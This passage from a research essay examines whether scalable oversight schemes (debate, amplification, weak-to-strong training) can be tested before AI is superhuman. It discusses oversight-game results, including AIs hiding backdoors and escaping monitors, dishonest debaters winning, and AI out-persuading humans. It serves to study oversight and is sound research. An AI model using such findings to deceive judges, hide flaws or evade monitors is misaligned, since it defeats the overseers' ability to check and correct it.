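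| Game | Overseers' skill as general ability rises | Opponents' skill as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The 51.7% estimate for debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimates for the other games are far lower, but a random overseer almost never wins those games.

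The flat line for debaters is more encouraging. When a stronger model argues both sides, both copies improve and the judge's task gets no harder. If that continued, the judge's success would depend on its own ability, not on how far ahead the debaters were. But Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one of the four the judges did not improve with general ability either. They also point out that some models may be better at arguing for certain positions, whether or not they are true.

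The percentages in the table also assume an overseer that works in stages, as in bootstrapping. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so this helps only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 300-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability. If the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability, a single stage leaves the overseer 100 points behind, and it wins 36% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, the overseer is 100 points ahead in each and wins each 64% of the time, so it wins both about 41% of the time. Without the 300-point advantage, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages only 6%.

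### How the answer depends on the fitted line

The 14 models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. The last column above is for a 400-point gap, so every percentage in it is an extrapolation.

The choice of line makes a large difference outside the tested range. Suppose the overseer and opponent are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and the opponent then gets stronger while the overseer stays the same. The table shows the overseer's chance of winning in a single stage under three invented assumptions about how fast the opponent's skill in the game grows.

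| Gap in general ability | Half a point of skill per point | One point per point | One point per point, then no growth beyond a gap of 274 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 36% | 36% |
| 274 | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| 400 | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.3% | 17% |

The last two columns are identical up to a gap of 274 points, so no experiment within that range could distinguish them. At 1,000 points, the chance in one column is more than 50 times the chance in the other. Engels and colleagues wrote in an online summary that their estimated success rates fall to about zero beyond a gap of around 1,000 points. This estimate depends on their assumption that skill keeps rising along the fitted lines.

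The researchers had reason to expect that skill at a game can stop rising as models become more capable. They first tried their method on a counting game in which two players take turns adding to a count and the one who reaches 21 wins. Weak models could not play it at all, and among mid-level models, the more capable ones played better. Once models were strong enough to find the winning strategy, further ability brought no benefit. For the four oversight games, the researchers used a statistical test to choose between a straight line and lines with flat sections. The test penalises complicated shapes, and it can detect a flat section only if some of the models have reached it.

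Backdoor Code shows how a line can fit current results and still mislead about stronger models. The opponent loses if its hidden flaw doesn't work, and weak models often failed to write a working one. Stronger models wrote working flaws more often, which made the opponents' line steep, but they were no better at hiding the flaws that worked. Once nearly every model can write a working flaw, the line might level off, or it might rise if models learn to hide flaws better. The present slope gives little information about either possibility.

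The Wargames result is also uncertain because the paper describes the escaping AI's skill as mostly constant, while the online summary by Engels and colleagues says it rises with general ability, though more slowly than the monitor's. A small difference in slope has little effect at general ability scores between 1103 and 1377, but a large effect far above that range.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Arena ratings reflect what users like as well as ability. The researchers told the models to be deceptive rather than training them to be. Failures at different stages may be connected, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong overall probability. The work is most useful for showing which two lines someone would need to measure before claiming that oversight will survive a larger gap. The estimated success rates of oversight generally fell as the gap grew.

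### People and models as judges

People have no Arena rating, and most of these experiments use a smaller model in place of a human judge. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a comparison of human and AI judges on the same debates. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Across five experiments, 507 people took part, along with several AI judges. The results below are for single judges, with no beliefs added to the models' instructions.

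| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant gain) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (significant gain) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant loss) |

People gained the most from debate (p = .028), but their final accuracy was only 57.6%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. A group of 92 judges guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. If the debates had only made people unsure enough to guess, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. People who consulted a single AI did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but they started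 near 50%, so a shift to guessing would not have raised their accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related subtopics. They had some people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. These people scored 50.6% before and 58.4% after (95% interval 49% to 67%). The later score was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests).

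The argument for transfer rests on comparing these people with those who answered about the claim they had read. The two groups' final scores were almost the same, but the interval for the difference ran from 15 points in favor of one group to 13 in favor of the other. That range is compatible with full transfer and with almost none, so the comparison does not establish transfer.

Most of the model judges already knew the answer, probably because the facts were in their training data, so they could only gain a little. The researchers tried to remove this advantage by telling half the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and the other half to hold a false one. The five larger models then started between 50% and 54%. GPT-4o rose by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Without the added belief, GPT-5.2 had gained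 but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had not, so no model gained significantly in both conditions.

An instruction to believe something is also a poor substitute for a belief. The same instruction told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a model may have been following it whether it kept a false answer or gave it up.

### What this does to experiments that use small models in place of people

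Debate talked Gemma-3-4B out of correct answers when the model was the judge, but it corrected the mistakes of human judges, so the result from one judge did not carry over to the other. A null result from a small model is therefore weaker evidence about human supervision than it appears, which somewhat weakens the evidence from early studies that used models as judges.

The same caution applies to positive results. Debate helped three of five pairs of models on code and logic, and it kept a small judge reliable for longer in DeepMind's training runs, but a person might not have done as well as judge. A small model has usually been trained on far more text than any person has read but may reason less well, whereas the people in the study by Carro and colleagues mainly lacked knowledge.

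Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at a moderate capability gap. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and the small open models were too weak to evaluate the arguments. They call the idea tentative because they did not vary the gap deliberately and because people differ from models in more than ability. Their own results also don't fit the idea well, since people gained the most even though Carro and colleagues think people had the largest gap.

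For a developer who plans to use an AI judge, as in RLAIF, the results from model judges apply directly. Researchers studying human supervision could use models as substitutes for people more safely if they first checked that both behaved alike on the same questions. This would require matching the two groups' starting accuracy and comparing which arguments changed their answers. If people and models gained on the same questions, cheap experiments with models would be informative about people. Otherwise, larger experiments would only make the results about models more precise.

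### Knowledge, reasoning and general ability

The reply about small gaps treats the gap as one quantity, but the experiments varied at least three: knowledge, reasoning and general ability.

An experiment can widen a gap in knowledge just by hiding a longer story from the judge, so success with a long story is little evidence about a system that reasons better than its judge. As a gap in reasoning widens, the judge may lose the ability to check the critic, which debate seemed to need in the tests on code and logic puzzles. A scheme could therefore improve over a range of gaps and then fail.

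General ability mixes the two with many other skills. Training compute and Arena ratings are convenient measures of general ability because every model has them, but neither would have predicted that a student would fall behind its teacher on corrupted photographs, or that chess and language benchmarks would show opposite trends.

A trend is most reliable within the range of gaps researchers have tested, for the same kind of task and supervisor. Burns and colleagues covered seven orders of magnitude in compute, but all their models came from one family and none was superhuman. Engels and colleagues covered 274 Arena points. The Claude agents developed their methods on a single pair of models.

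Researchers can test a trend before relying on it by predicting the result at the widest gap from the narrower ones, then measuring it. Burns and colleagues did part of this by setting GPT-4 aside while they developed their methods, but they still list reliable extrapolation across many orders of magnitude as an open problem. Wen and colleagues' trial on Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar purpose, and the gain didn't appear.

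Advancing in small stages, and measuring again at each one, reduces how far anyone has to extrapolate at once, but the risk of failure accumulates. If each of ten stages independently had a 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.

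## What could count against the schemes before AI is superhuman

People can refute forecasts about debate, amplification or weak-to-strong training, but not the methods themselves, because a training method is neither true nor false. One such forecast is that a judge's verdicts will stay accurate when the debaters are superhuman. A test on current models is evidence about that forecast only if certain assumptions hold about the debaters, the judge and the gap between them. In each of their three replies, proponents blame bad results on the failure of one of these assumptions. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about when such a defence is reasonable.

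### Refutation and blame

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced his view that a scientific theory must be refutable to Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation had predicted that stars close to the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory. By contrast, when Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, Adler explained it by feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. Popper thought Adler's theory could account equally well for a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

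Karl Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that a confirmation counts only if the prediction could have failed. He also warned that a theory's admirers can always rescue it from a failed test by adding an assumption for the purpose, but that doing so lowers its scientific status.

The physicist Pierre Duhem explains in *Physical Theory and Experiment* why refutation is harder than it looks. In one of his examples, F. E. Neumann held that the vibrations of polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and bright bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration.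 Henri Poincaré pointed out that physicists could keep Neumann's claim if they measured intensity by potential energy instead.

The experiment showed that at least one of a group of assumptions was wrong, but not which one. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel. He added that a physicist who blames one assumption can be only as sure of that conclusion as of all the other assumptions.

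### What one null result is worth

Duhem's last remark can be put into numbers. Take again the invented figures from the sceptic's case: an even chance that debate works, and a null result 60% of the time if it does and 80% if it does not. After one null result, the probability that debate works is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.8}=\frac{0.30}{0.70}\approx 43\%.$$

After a success, the probability is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. Before the test, someone with these beliefs gives a null result a 70% chance and a success a 30% chance. Weighted by those chances, 43% and 67% average to exactly 50%, the probability they started with. Someone who ignored the nulls but accepted the successes would end up at about 55% on average. They could expect to become more confident in debate just by running experiments, whether or not debate worked.

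The 60% chance that a working scheme shows no gain can be broken down further. Suppose the test is fair only if the debaters argue well enough, and the chance that they do is also 50%. If debate works and the debaters are good enough, the test shows no gain 40% of the time. In every other case it shows no gain 80% of the time. The average for a scheme that works is then 60%, as before. A null result now lowers confidence in the debaters from 50% to 43%, the same drop as for the scheme. This split changes if researchers measure the debaters' skill separately.

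| Chance that the debaters are good enough, from a separate check | Debate works, after a null result | Debate works, after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 75% |
| 90% | 35% | 74% |
| 50% (no check) | 43% | 67% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

A proponent who says the debaters were too weak is placing the experiment in the bottom row, where a success would not have been evidence for the scheme either. Proponents can legitimately wait for a bad result before checking the debaters, as long as they accept the fall to 33% if the debaters turn out to have been good enough. That commitment is easier to trust if someone wrote down in advance what "good enough" means.

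### Repairs that predict something

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, summed up Popper's standard of honesty as stating precisely when one would give up one's position. He thought this too simple as a rule for abandoning theories, since every theory faces contrary results from the start. One of his examples is William Prout's theory, which held that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The theory survived its refutation by the chemist Stas, who measured chlorine at 35.5. A defender of Prout could reply that chlorine purified by every known procedure was still not pure. This was close to the truth, because natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with different weights.

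A defender of a false theory could make the same move forever, so Lakatos judged the whole series of repairs instead of any single one. He called a series progressive if each new version predicts more than the one before it and some of the additional predictions come true, and degenerating if neither happens. The worst kind of repair only changes the meaning of words, so the theory predicts less than it did before.

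The extra prediction also has to be one that rival views do not already lead people to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos's favourite examples included Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict where and when a comet would return. He contrasted this with Marxists who explained the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague only after they had happened. He also allowed that a degenerating line of research may recover.

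Applied to scalable oversight, his test is whether the proponents' explanation for a null result predicts some new result, and whether anyone then found it. Having an explanation is not enough, since proponents can always come up with one.

### Choosing the measure first

To agree in advance on what would refute a scheme, people must choose a measure, and the usual one, the judge's accuracy, can mislead. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to it in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* because a judge who always trusts a mostly honest AI scores well without supervising anything. One of the researchers who answered Roger's post on open consultancy made the same point. In a quick trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

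They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much a protocol rewards an AI for arguing for the truth:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\top}-\log p_{\bot}.$$

Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is zero. Because logarithms can become infinite, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend using a version based on squared errors in practice, which simplifies to $2(p_{\top}-p_{\bot})$.

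The choice between such measures can reverse a conclusion. The invented judge described earlier faced solutions that were right 70% of the time. It first accepted 80% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones, but after a critic's attacks it accepted 20% and 5%. The table treats these rates as the judge's probabilities and includes the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses this coefficient to detect a judge that has become too lenient or too harsh.

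| Measure | Before the attacks | After the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 66.5% | 42.5% |
| ASD with logarithms | 0.21 | 1.39 |
| ASD with squared errors | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The judge has become far worse on accuracy, far better on the logarithmic ASD, and hardly different on the other two measures. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the data could report whichever result they preferred.

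Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure, the ASD, on 100 school mathematics problems. Some of the arguing models had a calculator, which the judge lacked. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored below a judge working alone. The researchers describe the experiment as a demonstration and say that it depends on current models imitating dishonest ones "reasonably well". The ASD suits any scheme in which an AI tries to persuade a judge. It does not replace the measure called "performance gap recovered" for weak-to-strong training, because that method relies on the student generalising beyond what its labels reward.

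Researchers also need to settle how large a test has to be and what counts as failure. To detect a rise in judge accuracy from 70% to 75% four times out of five, an experiment needs about 1,250 independent judgements in each condition. Engels and colleagues point out that other dangerous technologies have numerical limits on failure. American rules limit aircraft fatalities to less than one per 100,000 hours and core damage in nuclear reactors to less than once in 10,000 years. Scalable oversight appears to have no such agreed limit.

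### Results that would count against each scheme

With the measure fixed, we can name results on current models that would count against each scheme and be hard to explain away.

| Scheme | Result that would count against it | What to fix beforehand | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Its lead over training without an opponent shrinks as both debaters train harder | How much training each method gets, and the limits on the debaters | Partly, on competition mathematics |
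| Debate | On some class of questions, a dishonest debater usually beats a trained honest one | How to recognise the class before a debate starts, and the honest side's training budget | Yes with human debaters, hardly at all with trained models |
| Debate | A proof that one of its assumptions fails on questions that matter | The list of assumptions, and which questions matter | Partly |
| Amplification | Splitting questions loses accuracy however many parts people use | The range of parts, the number of people checking each part and their total time | No |
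| Weak-to-strong training | The gap recovered falls towards zero as the capability gap grows | The training method and the measure of the gap, with the widest gap kept for the end | Yes, and the answer differed by task |

One good measurement cannot rule out the shrinking lead, because the lead shrinks over the course of training. Suppose debate leads by eight points after some amount of training, six after twice as much and four after twice as much again. If the trend continued, two more doublings would erase the lead, but a researcher who stopped at the third measurement would report a success. The DeepMind runs came closest to testing for this trend, and debate kept its lead to the end of them, but only with a word limit on critics.

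The most direct evidence against debate would be a class of questions on which the dishonest side usually wins, since the theory says that an honest debater should have a winning strategy. But in a thousand debates, the dishonest side will win some by luck, and someone can always find a feature that those questions share afterwards. Researchers therefore need to identify the class on half of the questions and confirm it on the other half. If the honest side won only 80 of 200 debates on questions of that class in the second half, its true win rate on the class would very probably be below half (95% interval 33% to 47%).

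Proponents would reply that the honest debater needed more training, so the training budget has to be fixed in advance. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a critic trained with the help of the correct answers learned to convince the judge only slowly, perhaps because the judge was "too noisy and stubborn". An honest debater's failure to convince a stubborn judge would also be a problem for debate, and more training might not solve it. The obfuscated arguments that human debaters discovered in 2020 remain the best-known example of a dishonest strategy that won.

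The complaint about weak models doesn't apply to a proof, because a proof holds for debaters of any strength. But Duhem's problem still arises. A proof concerns a mathematical model of debate, and a proponent can dispute whether real debates resemble it. This dispute is easier to settle for the newer debate protocol, because researchers can check whether its stability assumption holds for the questions that AI developers most want to use debate for.

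The number of parts matters in amplification because errors on each part add up. Suppose that an argument passes only if every step passes, as in Ought's experiment. If each person checks one step and wrongly rejects a sound step 2% of the time, a sound argument passes 82% of the time with 10 steps, 36% with 50 and 13% with 100. Finer splitting helps only if people's error rate on each step falls faster than the number of steps rises.

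Several people can check each step and vote, which helps if their errors are independent. With three checkers, the error on a step falls to about 0.1%, and a sound argument of 100 steps passes 89% of the time. A fair test therefore has to allow repeated checks, or a proponent could blame a failure on the checkers' random errors. Voting cannot remove errors caused by splitting the question, which occurred with some of Ought's film reviews. If people splitting questions did worse than one person with the same total time, however many parts and checkers they used, that would be strong evidence against amplification. Ought compared only one layer of evidence with two, and nobody appears to have tried the full range.

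Burns and colleagues checked whether the share of the performance gap recovered fell as the gap between models widened, and found that it did on chess. A researcher can nearly always find some method that works on one pair of models, so it would be a stronger test to choose the method on narrow gaps, then apply it once, unchanged, to the widest. Anthropic's researchers did roughly this with Claude Sonnet 4.

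### Fields in which AI already exceeds its judges

Most tests create a gap between the AI and its judge by hiding information from the judge or using a small model in that role. In a few fields researchers no longer need to, because AI systems already outperform the people who would judge them.

AI's power to persuade people could count against the schemes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged messages with a person or an AI trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, had paid time to research them and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 percentage points further. Some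 debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Speed and length explain much of the AI's advantage. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Limiting the AI to human speed and length eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

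These conversations had one persuader and no correct answer, so they resemble consultancy and do not test debate. But the AI systems in them were better than people at something debate depends on. Researchers could have two such systems argue opposite sides of questions with known answers, before judges who cannot look anything up. If debate works, an equally fast opponent should cancel the advantage, and judges should be more accurate than they are alone. If judges were no more accurate after hearing unrestricted debaters, proponents could not plausibly blame weak debaters.

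The result on length also suggests a prediction about the word limits used in debate training. Limits on length removed the AI's persuasive advantage over experts, so they may also protect human judges from a superhuman debater. But the AI's advantage came largely from supplying more information, and a judge may need some of that information to reach the right answer. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their plans before collecting data, and debate researchers could do the same.

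Mathematics makes it possible to check answers that few people could judge. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the company released a 249-page manuscript along with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and that all ten formal proofs were fully verified. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the AI produced the mathematical arguments and that the company helped write them up and formalise the proofs.

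Earlier experiments could measure success only on questions that some person could already answer. Lean loosens that restriction because a computer can verify its proofs. Once a theorem has been verified, its negation must be false, so researchers can assign one debater the theorem and the other its negation. The judge could be a mathematician from a neighbouring field who sees the arguments but not the Lean file. In weak-to-strong training, the strong ceiling requires correct labels, and verified proofs could supply them for problems that people can't label reliably.

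Such a test would favour debate, because a mathematical dispute can narrow to a single step that someone can check. As with other easy tests, we would learn more from a failure than from a success. It would be particularly worrying if the dishonest side won with long arguments whose flaws the honest side could not find. A success would leave open whether debate works on questions without precise statements, such as which economic policy to choose. People would also have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the original problem, since Lean does not check this.

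Chess engines have long been stronger than any person, and they can grade every move. In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong organised games in which a weak player took advice from stronger players, some of whom were secretly trying to make the weak player lose. Researchers could repeat this experiment with AI advisers. A player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect about 9% of the available points. If the player follows every suggestion from an adviser as strong as the opponent, this should rise to about 50%. Researchers could then add a dishonest adviser of equal strength and measure how much of the gain remains. Reliably distinguishing a score of 9% from one of 20% takes about 160 games in each condition.

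One advantage of chess over reading questions is that the player has to use the advice repeatedly while the position changes, as a developer using AI advice on a long project would. But a chess engine offers moves without reasons, so a language model would have to supply the arguments, and it might explain the moves badly.

### Lakatos's test applied to the three replies

The reply that the debaters were too weak does well by Lakatos's standard when debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. The NYU team's 2023 prediction came true in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The prediction was also risky, because someone who thought persuasive skill helps liars as much as honest debaters would have expected no improvement in debate.

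On tasks where no information is hidden from the judge, debate's benefit is now explained only by how much more capable the critic is than the judge and by the judge's own checking. This explanation rules out more than the old one, since it implies that debate will not help where the critic is no more capable than the judge. Lakatos would want it to correctly predict results on new pairs of models, and so far only one follow-up supports it.

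Proponents can explain null results by saying that the models were not trying to deceive anyone. On its own, that explanation predicts nothing useful, since a better liar should make the judge's task harder. Proponents can make it testable by predicting that debate will keep a judge reliable even when training rewards models for winning. This prediction held in DeepMind's runs with a word limit and failed in those without one. The limit is a repair in Lakatos's sense, and it will count as progressive only if it also works, unchanged, on other subjects and with other judges, including people.

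The proponents' weakest reply is the one about small capability gaps. It can be tested as the claim that the share of the gap recovered stays the same or grows as the gap widens, which held on language benchmarks but not on chess. Training in stages fixed the chess result but did little on the other tasks. The suggestion by Carro and colleagues that debate works best at a moderate gap is compatible with almost any result, unless someone specifies beforehand how to recognise a moderate gap.

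So experiments can still refute the schemes despite these replies, at least when proponents state the schemes as trends. Experiments have already refuted some claims that proponents hoped were true. Disputes do not always narrow to a step that the judge can settle, debate training without limits does not always keep the critic honest enough to be useful, and simply copying a weak teacher's labels does not always close a steady share of the gap. Proponents reported several of these failures themselves and changed the schemes in response, sometimes by accepting a weaker guarantee.

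The charge does hold against anyone who will accept only a test under the full target conditions, because that position rules out nothing that people could observe before a superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a parallel charge against the pessimists in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, arguing that the theory of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about AI before superintelligence.

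Lakatos thought scientists should not abandon a theory until they have a better one. On that view, several bad results are no reason to stop research on debate. But a developer deciding whether to rely on debate can also choose not to build or deploy the system. To rely on debate, the developer needs evidence from tests that debate could have failed, not just the fact that nobody has refuted it.

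By Popper's standard, the most specific commitments so far are those already mentioned, from Burns and colleagues on practical benefit and from Gould and colleagues on checkable tasks. Neither group named a number or a date, and nobody appears to have made any such commitment for amplification.
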